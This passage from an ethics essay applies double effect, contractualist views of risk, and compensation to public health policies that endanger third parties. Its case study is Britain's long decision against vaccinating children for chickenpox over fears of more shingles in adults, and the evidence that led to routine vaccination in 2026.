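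The tactical bomber is safest at a high altitude, but he would hit fewer houses if he flew lower, within range of the enemy's guns. If the factory is important enough to justify the expected deaths from a high-altitude raid, staying there seems to satisfy Mangan's four conditions. Walzer would say he should fly lower. The pilot can regret the deaths without giving anything up, and the people in the houses can reasonably expect more from him than regret. Walzer accepts a limit to the risk soldiers must take, but he gives no formula for it.

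Not everyone agrees that soldiers should take on this risk. McMahan discusses a rival doctrine, the "priority of combatants", which gives more weight to the soldiers' own safety. He thinks it would be pointless to state such a doctrine exactly, because nobody in a war knows the relevant probabilities even approximately.

Health officials often have better figures than soldiers do, but they rarely bear the burden of a safer policy themselves. Making a policy safer for third parties may require taxpayers to spend more, or it may leave the people the policy protects at greater risk. Unlike the pilot who risks his own life by flying lower, an official who gives up some of that protection risks other people's lives. Walzer's argument therefore supports spending public money to protect third parties more clearly than it supports giving up other people's lives.

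### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a measure exposes each of two million people to a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, so 20 of them would be expected to die. It prevents 60 deaths in another group, a net gain of 40 lives. A costlier version would cause 5 deaths and prevent 55, a net gain of 50.

The cheaper version does more good than harm, so it passes the simple test. But the costlier version saves more lives on balance and kills fewer third parties, so the minimisation requirement and simple maximising both favour it if only lives matter. The two principles can lead to different choices once money matters too. If the extra money would prevent more than ten deaths elsewhere, a maximiser will keep the cheaper version and spend the money on preventing those deaths. Under the minimisation requirement, the authority owes some of that money to the people it is endangering, even if it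 could save more lives by helping others.

The two approaches also lead to different conclusions when only lives are counted, if the safer version protects fewer people. Suppose the safer version always causes 5 deaths, but the number of deaths it prevents varies.

| Version | Deaths caused | Deaths prevented | Net gain | Extra deaths in the protected group for each third party spared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
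| Original | 20 | 60 | 40 | – |
| Safer, slightly less effective | 5 | 55 | 50 | 0.33 |
| Safer, less effective | 5 | 45 | 40 | 1 |
| Safer, much less effective | 5 | 40 | 35 | 1.33 |
| Safer, barely effective | 5 | 20 | 15 | 2.67 |

If the safer version prevents 45 deaths, a maximiser is indifferent between it and the original, while the minimisation requirement favours the safer version. If it prevents fewer than 45, a maximiser prefers the original. If it prevents 40, the authority would have to accept 20 more deaths in the protected group to spare 15 third parties, and someone who takes the minimisation requirement seriously might agree to that. If it prevents only 20, the authority would have to accept 40 more deaths to spare the same 15 people, and Walzer's limit on the sacrifice required seems to apply.

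We can express the disagreement as a weight, *w*, where each death the measure causes counts as much as *w* deaths that it fails to prevent. The original measure is then worth 60 − 20*w*, and a safer version that prevents 40 deaths is worth 40 − 5*w*. The safer version is better if *w* is more than 4/3. If the safer version prevents only 20 deaths, *w* must be more than 8/3. The weight cannot go much higher without ruling out the original measure altogether, since 60 − 20*w* falls to zero when *w* is 3.

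The distinction between doing and allowing offers a reason to set *w* above one when the measure itself kills the third parties, since the authority merely fails to prevent the other deaths. If the authority only lets the third parties catch a virus, it allows the deaths on both sides, so this reason no longer applies. Setting *w* above one would then need another justification, such as the fact that the third parties gain nothing from the policy.

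### Small risks and certain deaths

The worked example treats 20 expected deaths as 20 deaths, however thinly the risk is spread. Kamm (2024), in *Health Policy and Innocent Threats*, doubts that the total is all that matters. In the usual trolley case, the one person on the side track is certain to die if the trolley is turned. Kamm imagines turning it into a crowd of thousands instead, where it will also kill one person. The number of deaths is the same, but each person in the crowd had only a small chance of dying. She thinks this difference may matter morally, and that it can be lost in public health statistics that give only the number of people who will die.

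She credits the philosopher Johann Frick with the most forceful argument for this view. Frick starts from Scanlon's contractualism, on which an act is right if it follows a principle that no individual could reasonably reject. Each person may object only on her own behalf, so a million people who would each avoid a headache cannot combine their complaints to outweigh one person's death.

Proportionality is simple to judge when we know who will suffer what, but it is less clear how strongly someone can complain about a risk. On the ex ante view, we judge a policy by each person's risk beforehand, so someone with a 1 in 1,000 chance of death has a thousandth of the complaint she would have against certain death. On the ex post view, we judge it by the harms people actually suffer, so if somebody is going to die, her complaint counts in full, even if we cannot yet name her.

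Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, sets out the example that Frick uses to compare the two views. A virus will kill a million children unless we make one of three vaccines:

- Vaccine 1 saves every child but permanently paralyses one of each child's legs.
- Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying, independently of the others.
- Vaccine 3 saves 999,000 children unharmed and is certain to fail for 1,000 children whom we can identify.

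Vaccine 2 should lead to about 1,000 deaths, the same number as Vaccine 3. Vaccine 1 is better than both on the ex post view, because losing the use of a leg is not as bad as dying. Vaccine 2 is best on the ex ante view.

Frick supports Vaccine 2 by considering one child at a time. Suppose a life in full health is worth 10 to a girl called Ann, a life with one paralysed leg is worth 8, and death is worth 0. Vaccine 1 gives her 8 for certain, while Vaccine 2 has an expected value of 9.99. If we cared only about Ann, we would give her Vaccine 2. The same is true of every other child, so we can tell all of them, including those who turn out to be unlucky, that we did what was best for them given what we knew.

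The obvious objection is that with so many children, someone is practically certain to die. Sophia Reibetanz, quoted in Endörfer's *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (2025), argues that once we know a principle will affect someone in a certain way, we should give that person's complaint full weight, whoever she turns out to be.

Frick replies that knowing that someone will die is different from knowing of a particular person that they will die. We can point to a child we are abandoning if we use Vaccine 3, but not if we use Vaccine 2. Adding another million children makes a death more certain, but it doesn't make the vaccine any worse for Ann. If it was right to give it to her alone, it is hard to see how she could object to other children getting it too.

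Rüger tests this reply with a case in which a villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes. We must let him shoot either at one box made of ordinary glass, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, whose thicker glass will stop the bullets but shatter and slightly disfigure the hostages. If we can see that Zeta is in the weak box, contractualists agree that we should save her. Now suppose the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in which. If disfigurement reduces the value of a life from 10 to 9.5, each hostage has an expected value of about 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. On the ex ante view, we should therefore let him kill the person in the weak box. Rüger sees no reason why making the glass opaque should change the answer.

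Ex ante contractualists could reply that every hostage would want us to choose this way, which was not true when everyone could see Zeta. But the example shows that an average risk can depend on our ignorance. Suppose the 20 people who will die in the worked example all have the same undiagnosed immune disorder. On the authority's information, everyone has a 1 in 100,000 risk, although these 20 are in far greater danger than anyone else. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes an "objective" ex ante view, which discounts complaints by the objective risk rather than by the risk estimated from what we know.

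Frick considers a vaccine that will fail for some children whom only a very expensive test could identify. He thinks we may still use it, because there are justifiable limits on what we must spend to learn about each child. This seems reasonable, but it also means an authority cannot rely on the average risk if it could cheaply find and protect the people in most danger.

### When the people at risk gain nothing

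Frick's argument about Ann works because every child in his example needs a vaccine. The two million third parties in the worked example gain nothing, so the authority cannot tell any of them that it did what was best for them.

Some writers think that no benefit could justify killing innocent third parties. Trumbull (2023), in *Proportionality, Double Effects, and the Innocent Bystander Problem in War*, argues that double effect cannot justify attacks that will foreseeably harm innocent civilians, since people must do something morally relevant to forfeit their right to life. If this argument also applied to every small risk, it would rule out most of what a large society does, including air travel. A right not to be killed therefore can't simply be a right against any risk of being killed.

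Kamm distinguishes between preventing people from harming others and making them benefit others. An authority that makes an infectious person wear a mask is preventing her from harming people. An authority that required vaccinated people to circulate in the community, forming a protective "cocoon" around those who cannot have the vaccine, would be making them provide a benefit, which is harder to justify requiring. By the same reasoning, exposing third parties to infection to protect a group they do not threaten needs a stronger justification than restricting people who do threaten it.

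We can use one of Frick's cases to compare how the ex ante and ex post views deal with conflicts between two groups. A miner called Jones is trapped and will die unless we pay for an expensive rescue. With the same money, we could reduce the risk of a fatal accident for 100 other miners from 3% to 1% each, which should save two lives. On the ex ante view, we should rescue Jones, because he faces certain death and the risk to each of the others would fall by only two percentage points.

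In the worked example, this way of comparing claims makes the verdict depend on the size of the protected group. If the group has 600,000 members, preventing 60 deaths reduces each member's risk by 1 in 10,000. Each member's claim is therefore ten times as strong as a third party's complaint, and the ex ante view permits the measure. If the group has 60 million members, each member's risk falls by only 1 in a million, and each third party's complaint is ten times as strong as a member's claim. The ex ante view then forbids the measure, although it still causes 20 deaths and prevents 60.

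Frick concedes that his view goes too far when the numbers are large. With 1,000 other miners instead of 100, about 20 of them would be expected to die if Jones were rescued, and Frick thinks that at some number like this we should let Jones die. He would add a principle concerned with people's well-being in general. Rüger calls this an ad hoc appeal to utilitarianism and points out that ex post contractualists could add the same principle.

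The ex post view can permit a measure that kills some third parties if it saves more people from death. Somebody will die whatever the authority does, so the strongest complaints on each side are equal, and many contractualists let the larger number break the tie. But if the measure kills a third party and only prevents a painful, nonfatal illness, the ex post view forbids it, because one person's death outweighs any number of illnesses. The ex ante view can permit it, since a good chance of avoiding the illness may benefit each protected person more than a tiny risk of death harms each third party.

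This difference matters for any policy that exposes one group to a small risk of death to spare another group pain. *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* (Francis 2024) rejects the most popular versions of both views. *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"* (John 2014) finds that the ex ante view fits our intuitions in many public health cases, but perhaps not all. Since each view has unacceptable results in some cases, it seems safest to report both the risk to each person and the expected number of deaths, and to be suspicious of a policy that looks acceptable on only one measure.

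### Consent and children

Consent can justify exposing people to a risk they would be entitled to refuse, but consent is not one of the doctrine's four conditions. An authority cannot ask two million people individually, so it usually has to argue that they would have good reason to agree.

For children, whether a risk is proportionate has to depend on what someone acting for them would accept. A guardian who cared only about Ann would choose Vaccine 2 for her. The same guardian would refuse even a 1 in 100,000 risk on behalf of a child who gained nothing from it.

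Adults may sometimes expose a child to a risk for someone else's sake. Nobody thinks parents wrong their children by driving them to visit a sick neighbour. But parents know their own children, share their lives and can make it up to them in other ways. An authority that decides for other people's children has less justification for putting them at risk to protect strangers. Children also cannot protect themselves after a warning, as an adult might by staying at home or paying for a vaccine, so an authority that exposes them has to take more of the precautions itself.

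### Paying for the harm

Compensation can make a risk easier to justify if it goes to the right people. Endörfer discusses Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies but loses an arm when debris falls from an aeroplane. Ten million people live under flight paths without benefiting from air travel, and each has a one in a million chance of such an injury. For the same expected cost of $5 million, we could pay $500,000 to each person who is injured, or give everyone at risk 50 cents in advance and nothing more.

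The two schemes have the same expected value for each person beforehand, so the ex ante view gives us no reason to prefer the first. If we raised the advance payment to a dollar, someone who was neutral about risk would prefer the second. Endörfer finds it callous to hand Jeb a dollar and tell him we owe him nothing for his arm. An ex ante contractualist could say we still have a duty to help him because he is injured. But if this duty only requires us to get him to hospital, he remains much worse off than he needs to be. If it requires enough help to make up for his loss, the ex post view would permit air travel too, and the ex ante view loses its main advantage, that it forbids less.

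In an infection policy, a promise of lifelong support for any child whom the disease disables is morally worth more than a small benefit to every child at risk. This support also adds to the policy's cost, so officials should include it when they compare the policy with a safer one.

Death is different because no later payment can compensate the person who died. Money for her parents compensates only for their own loss. On the ex post view, policies that are almost certain to kill someone are therefore still hard to justify unless they prevent comparably serious harms.

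Some risks are unacceptable even with full compensation. Endörfer imagines a man who loads five rounds into a six-chambered revolver, aims at a stranger's legs, pulls the trigger once and pays in full for any injury. Both kinds of contractualist would condemn him, because people can object to such treatment regardless of how it affects their well-being. Similarly, if an authority relies on some people's infections to protect others, paying the families may reduce their losses, but they can still object that the authority used them.

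## What was the evidence that chickenpox in children limits shingles in adults?

Britain did not routinely vaccinate children against chickenpox until January 2026. Its official vaccine advisers decided against it in 2009, mainly because they expected more middle-aged adults to get shingles if children stopped catching chickenpox. Later research suggests that contact with infected children gives adults some protection, but much less than the advisers assumed.

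### One virus, two diseases

Chickenpox, or varicella, is a person's first infection with the varicella zoster virus. The virus then lies dormant in nerve cells for life and can reactivate as shingles. Gershon, Gershon and Shapiro (2021), in *Live Attenuated Varicella Vaccine*, estimate that this happens to roughly 30% of people who have had chickenpox. Because shingles comes from virus already in the body, adults do not catch it from children with chickenpox. But an adult with shingles can give chickenpox to someone who has never had it.

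Most people who develop shingles still have antibodies to the virus, so antibodies don't seem to prevent it. Protection comes mainly from T cells, which attack infected cells, and it weakens with age, particularly after 50. In 1965, the English family doctor Edgar Hope-Simpson proposed that contact with chickenpox renews this immunity, an effect now called exogenous boosting. He thought the dormant virus could also renew it by briefly reactivating without causing symptoms, which is called endogenous boosting.

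Vaccinating children would remove only exogenous boosting. If Hope-Simpson was right about its effect, adults who already carry the virus would get more shingles in the years after vaccination began. The rise would be temporary, because vaccinated children grow up with a much lower risk of shingles. The vaccine contains a weakened live virus that can also lie dormant, but it reactivates far less often than the natural virus.

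### How serious are the two diseases?

About half of British children have had chickenpox by the age of four and 90% by the age of ten, according to the Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation, which advises the UK government (JCVI, 2023). Most are unwell for several days and miss at least five days of school or nursery. A few develop bacterial skin infections and, in rare cases, pneumonitis, encephalitis or a stroke.

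*Varicella* (2026), the UK Health Security Agency's guidance for people who give vaccines, puts the death rate from chickenpox without vaccination at 2.6 per 100,000 cases. It also reports an average of 4,694 chickenpox-related hospital admissions a year in England between 2004 and 2017, 38% of them with a recorded complication. Hazell (2025), a doctor writing for the Royal College of General Practitioners, puts deaths in the UK at around 20 a year. Hospital figures probably understate the harm, because staff often record the complication but not the chickenpox that caused it.

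In 2025, the last year before routine vaccination, 3,037 people under 18 went to hospital with chickenpox in England. Wilkinson (2026), in *Over 3,000 children hospitalised with chickenpox in England in 2025*, also reports about 15,000 GP consultations. That figure covers only about a third of practices, according to Powell in *New report shows toll of Chickenpox with over 3,000 infants hospitalised*, so the national total must have been considerably higher.

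Fewer people get shingles than chickenpox, but a typical case of shingles is worse. Sauboin, Holl and colleagues estimate in *The impact of childhood varicella vaccination on the incidence of herpes zoster* (2019) that about 4 in 1,000 French people get shingles each year, rising to 9 in 1,000 among those aged 65 or over. The common complication people fear most is post-herpetic neuralgia, pain that lasts more than three months. It is rare in otherwise healthy people under 55, so many of the middle-aged adults whom the British advisers worried about would have had a painful illness but recovered fully.

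### The models that influenced policy

Marc Brisson and colleagues made the most influential estimate of exogenous boosting in 2002. According to *Herpes Zoster Risk Reduction through Exposure to Chickenpox Patients* (Ogunjimi, Van Damme and Beutels, 2013), Brisson's team used a survey of more than 500,000 people in England and Wales, in which those living with children got shingles 25% less often than those who didn't. The team fitted a mathematical model to these data and concluded that a boost protects an adult for 20 years on average (95% confidence interval 7 to 41 years).

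They projected that mass vaccination in the United States could cause 21 million extra cases of shingles and 5,000 deaths over 50 years. Before the vaccine, according to Gershon and colleagues, chickenpox killed about 100 Americans a year, which also comes to 5,000 over 50 years. On these figures, vaccination might save no lives on balance over that period.

Albert Jan van Hoek and colleagues then modelled vaccination in England. They used survey data on how often people of different ages meet, but set the duration of boosting at 20 years rather than estimating it again. Models of this type also assumed that a boost gives complete protection until it wears off.

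The English model reproduced existing shingles rates well, but this was weak evidence that boosts last 20 years. Modellers can't observe how often the virus reactivates in people who have lost their protection, so they choose whatever rate makes the model match the recorded cases. If they assume that boosts last longer, they can compensate with a higher reactivation rate. Models that assume very different durations can therefore match the same recorded cases but predict different shingles rates in the future.

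Sauboin and colleagues, several of whom worked for the chickenpox vaccine maker GSK, show how much the duration of immunity to shingles matters. They modelled a two-dose vaccination programme in France and varied both how long this immunity lasts and how much of the boosting comes from contact with children.

| Duration of immunity | Share of boosting from contact | Largest rise in shingles | Years above the original rate |
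|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | All | 1.3% | 3 |
| 2 years | Half | 0.3% | 2 |
| 10 years | All | 3.7% | 21 |
| 10 years | Half | 0.8% | 3 |
| 20 years | All | 5.7% | 33 |
| 20 years | Half | 1.0% | 9 |

In every scenario, shingles was at least 60% less common after 80 years than before vaccination. Even with 20-year immunity, the early rise was much smaller than Brisson's team had projected, so the models must differ in other ways too.

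### Why the JCVI said no in 2009

In 2009 the JCVI considered vaccinating children against chickenpox alongside a shingles vaccine for older adults. Van Hoek's modelling suggested that the combined programme would probably not be cost-effective within 30 to 50 years, and would become so only after 80 to 100. The main reason was the extra shingles in middle-aged adults, who would no longer get immune boosts from exposure to chickenpox but were too young for the shingles vaccine. In the model, this increase peaked about 20 years after the programme began.

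The committee therefore recommended only the shingles vaccine, for people in their seventies, and that programme began in 2013. It also agreed to reconsider the chickenpox vaccine when there was better evidence on boosting. Better evidence could not settle the ethical question of whether a government may count adults' protection as a reason to leave children unvaccinated.

### Does contact with chickenpox protect adults?

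By 2013 there were many studies, but they disagreed. Ogunjimi and colleagues reviewed 40 and concluded that exogenous boosting exists, "although not for all persons, nor in all situations". In an English study of 244 people with shingles and 485 without, those who had met more than three people with chickenpox had about a quarter of the odds of getting shingles. But among 920 French monks and nuns in contemplative orders, who rarely meet children, 16.2% had had shingles, compared with 15.1% of other French people, a difference that chance could explain.

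Blood tests also gave mixed results. Researchers followed 16 adults whose families had chickenpox at home, and T cells that recognise the virus surged in 11 of them but not in the other five.

The most careful study of exposure, *Risk of herpes zoster after exposure to varicella* (Forbes, Douglas and colleagues, 2020), used British general practice and hospital records from 1997 to 2018 to identify 9,604 adults who had had shingles and had lived with a child who caught chickenpox. It was a self-controlled case series, a design that compares different periods in the same person's life. If exposure protects against shingles, there should be fewer cases in the years after the child's illness than at other times, after adjusting for age, season and calendar year.

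| Time since the child's chickenpox | Shingles rate compared with other times | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2 years | 0.67 | 0.62 to 0.73 |
| 2 to 5 years | 0.69 | 0.63 to 0.76 |
| 5 to 10 years | 0.69 | 0.61 to 0.77 |
| 10 to 20 years | 0.73 | 0.62 to 0.87 |

Adults were a third less likely to get shingles in the first two years after exposure to a child with chickenpox, and the protection had barely faded after a decade. Contrary to the older models, it was never close to complete. The effect was stronger in men than in women, and a second exposure did not seem to add to it.

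The design avoids a serious problem with comparing parents to other adults, who may differ from them in health, income and much else. The researchers also repeated the analysis with childhood gastroenteritis, which should not affect shingles, and found no effect. They left out the 60 days before each child's chickenpox, when shingles in the adults was almost three times as common as usual, probably because some of the adults infected the children.

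The long-term effect is less certain than the short-term one. Nearly all the comparison time came before the child's illness, since only seven cases of shingles occurred more than 20 years after it. The study was therefore mostly comparing people with their younger selves, and shingles becomes more common with age. Before any adjustment, the rate 10 to 20 years after exposure was 25% higher than at other times. Adjusting for age and other factors turned this into a 27% reduction. To check the adjustment, the researchers applied it to hip fractures, which also increase with age, and most of their apparent link with chickenpox exposure disappeared. This is reassuring, but the result for later years still depends heavily on the adjustment being right.

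Unrecorded chickenpox could bias the results in either direction. If a child with chickenpox never saw a doctor, the study counted some exposed years as unexposed, which would hide part of the effect. But if the children who did see a doctor were sicker than average, they may have boosted adults' immunity more than a typical case would.

### What happened in the United States

The United States introduced routine chickenpox vaccination in 1995, which let researchers study how shingles rates change across a whole population when chickenpox becomes rare. Jessica Leung and colleagues reported in 2011 that the shingles rate in a large insurance database had risen by 98% between 1993 and 2006. But the rate was already rising before vaccination began, and it was no higher among adults in states where more children had been vaccinated.

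One detail of that study does support boosting. At first, adults aged 20 to 50 with young children had less shingles than those without. As chickenpox disappeared, shingles increased faster among the parents until the two groups had the same rate. This is what we would expect if exposure to their children's chickenpox had been boosting the parents' immunity and then stopped.

In 2022 Leung and colleagues compared Americans born before and after the vaccination programme started. According to the JCVI's summary of the American findings, shingles had been increasing before 1995, continued to increase at the same rate afterwards, and had since levelled off. Nobody knows why it was increasing. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention concluded that the data did not support predictions that vaccination would increase shingles.

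This is strong evidence against the 2002 projection. Twenty-one million extra cases over 50 years is an average of 420,000 a year. If Americans got shingles at about the French rate, they had a little over a million cases a year at the time, so the projection meant an increase of more than a third. That should have been visible on top of the existing trend.

If boosts are short-lived, shingles might rise by only 1% or so for a few years, as in the model by Sauboin and colleagues. Nobody could detect such a small rise while the overall rate was doubling for unknown reasons. The American data can therefore rule out a large effect on shingles, but they can't show that boosting doesn't happen.

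### Why the JCVI changed its mind

The JCVI recommended routine vaccination in November 2023, after a sub-committee had spent two years reviewing the evidence. Researchers at the University of Cambridge fitted a new model to the American data and then to British data. On this basis, the committee decided that 20 years was too high an estimate of how long a boost lasts. It thought about 3 years was likely, and it also tested durations of 1 and 5 years.

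The new model still allowed for some extra shingles, so the committee had not ruled out harm to adults. Adams explains in *England is set to introduce a varicella vaccine. Why now?*, a blog post from Cambridge, that the costs and lost quality of life from shingles were now smaller than the savings from preventing chickenpox.

It had also learned more about how chickenpox affects children. Researchers at the University of Bristol studied children in hospital and families at home, and measured the loss in quality-adjusted life years, which combine how long people live with how healthy they are. After the price of the vaccine, this loss had the most influence on whether the programme was cost-effective. The shorter boost removed the main objection from 2009, but the case for vaccination also depended on giving more weight to the children's illness.

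The UK Health Security Agency's press release, *JCVI recommends chickenpox vaccine in childhood immunisation programme*, gave the public a simpler account. It said that the old theory predicted a problematic rise in shingles "for as long as 20 years", and that an American study had "disproved that theory". Yet it also said that adults benefit from a boost to their immunity when they encounter chickenpox. The JCVI's own statement, published the same day, accepted that this boost occurs but said it was shorter than previously thought.

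The release also seems to have confused two periods. The 20 years in the JCVI's statement is how long a boost was supposed to protect one adult. Forbes and colleagues describe concerns that the predicted rise in shingles across the population would last longer, about 30 to 50 years.

### Does the British study fit a three-year boost?

Forbes and colleagues found a 27% reduction in shingles between 10 and 20 years after exposure, which at first sight conflicts with protection lasting only about three years. They recommended that modellers assume a weaker effect, a reduction of about 30%, but did not suggest shortening its duration to three years. The JCVI's statement mentions study data on boosting but does not cite this study.

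The two are closer if we compare the total protection from one exposure. Complete protection for three years removes three years' worth of shingles risk. The reductions in the British study add up as follows, if the underlying risk stays constant:

(2 × 0.33) + (3 × 0.31) + (5 × 0.31) + (10 × 0.27) ≈ 5.8 years

A weak effect lasting 20 years protects about as much as complete protection for 6 years. Six years is twice the JCVI's main estimate and slightly above the highest value it tested, but less than a third of what the 2009 model assumed. The comparison is rough, since adults may meet infected children repeatedly and their risk of shingles increases with age. Still, it suggests that the JCVI was right to reduce the assumed effect substantially, though it may have reduced it too far.

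The timing would still differ. With a strong but short boost, any rise in shingles should come soon after vaccination starts and end quickly, while a weak boost that lasts for decades would spread the extra cases over a longer period.

### The British programme since 2026

All four countries of the UK began routine vaccination in January 2026. Children get a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and varicella (MMRV) at 12 and 18 months. In November the health service also began offering a single dose to children born between January 2020 and August 2022 who have not had chickenpox. That offer runs until March 2028.

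Early uptake of MMRV is similar to that of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine it replaced. In England, 77.7% of children reaching 15 months in April had received a first dose, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *UK childhood vaccination rates decline in first quarter of 2026*. In May, *Provisional childhood vaccine coverage* (2026) reported 78.7%, ranging from 71.2% in London to 83.1% in the South West. Local areas varied more, from 51.7% in Hackney and the City of London to 93.3% in County Durham. These children had been eligible for only three months, and some will catch up later. The May report had too little data to give a figure for second doses.

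It is too early to know how the programme will affect shingles. The clearest evidence should come from adults under 60, because Britain plans eventually to offer everyone older a shingles vaccine, which will hide the effect of losing the immune boosts that come from exposure to chickenpox. If the JCVI is right about how long a boost lasts, any rise in shingles among younger adults should be small and appear within a few years.

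In 2020 Forbes and colleagues listed China and 17 European countries, including the UK, among the countries that did not routinely vaccinate children against chickenpox, partly because of fears about shingles. The UK has since started doing so, years after the United States, Canada, Australia and Germany.

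## Can double effect defend letting children catch chickenpox to protect adults?

Malm and Navin argued in *Pox Parties for Grannies?* (2020) that leaving children unvaccinated against chickenpox would be wrong even if the British advisers of 2009 were right about boosting and chickenpox in children spares many adults from shingles. The *American Journal of Bioethics* published their article with a series of replies.

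### Malm and Navin's objections

They condemn any policy that discourages routine chickenpox vaccination in order to prevent shingles in other people. They argue that such a policy harms children and treats them as mere means, a phrase from Kant. People often use one another as means without doing wrong. A passenger uses a bus driver to get to work, but the driver has agreed to do the job and earns a wage. A four-year-old with chickenpox has not agreed to protect adults, and they give her nothing in return. Gershon and colleagues similarly object that the policy reverses the usual rule that adults should protect defenceless children.

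Malm and Navin also think the policy conflicts with how parents should treat their children. An example would be a father who takes his daughter to play with an infected child to boost the immunity of her grandmother, who lives with them. Real pox parties were meant to benefit the child who fell ill. According to the British Society for Immunology, parents hoped their children would "get it over with" early.

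Doctors, they argue, have similar duties to their patients. A paediatrician who advised against a vaccine because one patient's illness would help others would be failing that patient. These comparisons are weaker when applied to a government, because it has duties to adults that the father and the paediatrician don't have. But a government that relies on boosting needs family doctors to pass on its advice, and parents usually assume a doctor's advice about their child is for the child's benefit.

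Finally, Malm and Navin say that such policies seem incompatible with transparency. The British record partly contradicts this. NHS 111 Wales' *Chickenpox vaccine FAQs* told parents that if you vaccinate children, "you lose this natural boosting" and there will be more shingles. Pharmaceutical Technology's *The UK’s Approach to Chickenpox Vaccination* described this as using "children as living booster jabs", but the health service had not hidden it. Openness did put the policy at some risk, because British parents could buy the vaccine privately. If most of them had done so after reading the official explanation, the boosting would have stopped, so the policy relied on most parents being unwilling or unable to pay.

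### The four conditions

The act is leaving a vaccine out of the free childhood programme. Health services leave out many useful treatments, so this type of act seems morally neutral. Calling it "letting children fall ill to protect adults" makes it sound much worse, but that description includes the officials' plan, which the third condition is meant to judge.

The policy also meets the second condition as Mangan understood it. No official wants children to have chickenpox for its own sake, and preventing a painful illness in adults is a good end. Connell's stricter version requires officials to achieve the good effect without the bad one if they can, so they would have to consider giving adults a shingles vaccine instead.

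The policy fails the third condition because children's infections are the means of protecting adults. A child catches chickenpox and exposes an adult to the virus, the adult's T cells respond, and the virus already in the adult's nerves stays dormant for longer. If no child caught chickenpox, none of the later steps would happen.

An unvaccinated child who catches chickenpox almost always gets the rash, so officials cannot say, as they could for some viruses, that they need only a silent infection. Under McMahan's revised doctrine, the rash and fever count against officials just as an intended harm would, if several days of illness are a significant harm. The rare stroke or death does not help any adult, so on most accounts it remains a side effect. Officials who rely on boosting therefore intend something much less terrible than the terror bomber does, though they intend it for far more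 children.

Defenders of the absolute version must decide whether a few days of illness is a harm that nobody may use as a means. The children are more like the subjects of Moschella's researcher than the dentist's patient. Those subjects can reasonably complain that the researcher disregards their health, even if the disease he gives them is mild. Under the comparative version, officials may still be able to justify the policy if the benefit is large enough.

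Applying the fourth condition takes some arithmetic. Suppose 100 children catch chickenpox, and each lives with two adults who carry the virus. Each adult would otherwise have a 4 in 1,000 chance of shingles every year, and a boost gives complete protection for 20 years, as the 2009 model assumed. The infections would then prevent 16 cases of shingles (100 × 2 × 20 × 0.004). Since shingles is usually the worse illness, someone could reasonably think this a good exchange.

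But about 30 of those 100 children will eventually get shingles, because the virus stays in their nerves, and vaccination would have prevented many of those cases. The policy therefore seems to cause more shingles in the long run than it prevents. These figures are rough because they leave out grandparents and teachers, who may also get boosts, and ignore the overlap when two children in one family are infected within a few years of each other. Still, the pattern was similar in the 2009 model, where vaccination became cost-effective only in the very long run.

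### What can a defender say?

A defender of the policy could say that nobody intends children to become ill, that the government only allows them to catch a virus that was already circulating, and that it is right not to run a vaccination programme that would harm adults.

The first claim is true if it means that officials don't want children to be ill for its own sake. Some evidence also suggests that they were not trying to keep infections up. During the COVID-19 pandemic, restrictions on social mixing reduced chickenpox among young children. If the JCVI had been guided by the need for infections, in Nagel's sense, it should have worried that adults were missing their boosts. Instead, it mentioned the fall as a reason to vaccinate older children who had missed the disease. This counts in the officials' favour, though by then they had started to doubt that boosting mattered much. Liao's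 nut allergy example also shows that a person can intend a harm without being willing to make further efforts to bring it about.

The second claim is also true, but it doesn't answer the objection. McMahan describes a bystander who lets an enemy kill a man because she wants doctors to be able to use his organs. She only allows the death, yet most people think she acts wrongly. The objection depends on why the government allows the infections.

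Kamm's distinction between acting *because* something will happen and acting *in order to* make it happen might help the defender more. Officials could say they left the vaccine out to save money, and did so because they knew infected children would protect adults. The money saved is like the fun in Kamm's party example, since it does not depend on anyone catching chickenpox.

This could describe a committee concerned about value for money, but it does not fit the NHS page's explanation that adults would lose natural boosting and get more shingles if children were vaccinated. If the aim is to prevent that shingles, the children's infections are the means, and there is no independent benefit corresponding to the fun in Kamm's example. Even if the committee does not intend the infections under Kamm's distinction, it still has to justify relying on them. The JCVI says that vaccination looked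 like poor value in 2009 mainly because of the extra shingles, so the money saved would probably not have been a sufficient reason by itself not to vaccinate.

### If the government vaccinates instead

Suppose the government offers the vaccine, foreseeing that adults will get more shingles. The vaccine protects children by making them immune, and the adults' shingles contributes nothing to this. If no adult could get shingles, the children would benefit just as much. The extra shingles is therefore a side effect, and the only remaining question is whether the benefit to children is proportionate to the harm to adults.

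Vaccination has other side effects. The JCVI cites an American estimate that giving the combined MMRV vaccine as a first dose causes one extra febrile seizure per 2,300 doses, compared with giving separate vaccines at the same visit. These seizures are usually harmless, and the vaccine also protects the children who risk them. More seriously, some older children might miss both the vaccine and the disease, then catch chickenpox as adults, when it is often more dangerous. The JCVI recommended a catch-up programme to prevent this, and a planner who takes the minimisation requirement seriously would do the same.

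On the 2009 figures, vaccination would cause enough extra shingles to do more harm than good for several decades. If the doctrine's proportionality condition requires the good to outweigh the bad over that period, the government may not vaccinate. But if it cancels the programme to avoid the extra shingles, it is relying on children's infections to protect adults, which the absolute version of the doctrine also forbids. The government would then do wrong whatever it chose, and Anscombe used the distinction between intending and foreseeing to avoid such situations.

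Losing the boosts arguably shouldn't count as a harm. In Scanlon's transplant case, curing one patient means that five others don't get his organs. Nobody thinks the doctors need a reason grave enough to outweigh five deaths before they may give him his drug. The five lose a benefit that they could have had only through his death. Similarly, vaccination takes away protection that adults could have had only through children's illness. If the five patients' loss doesn't count against treating the one, it is hard to see why the adults' loss should count against vaccinating the children. On this view, the government may vaccinate even if the 2009 figures are right.

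Luyten, Ogunjimi and Beutels (2014), in *Varicella-zoster virus vaccination under the exogenous boosting hypothesis*, reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They answer the possible objection that shingles caused by a vaccination policy is man-made, whereas chickenpox is natural, by arguing that a government that vaccinates could still count as merely *allowing* the extra shingles. This is plausible, because the virus is already in the adults' bodies. They add that preferring the natural pattern of disease depends on a view of nature that many people do not share.

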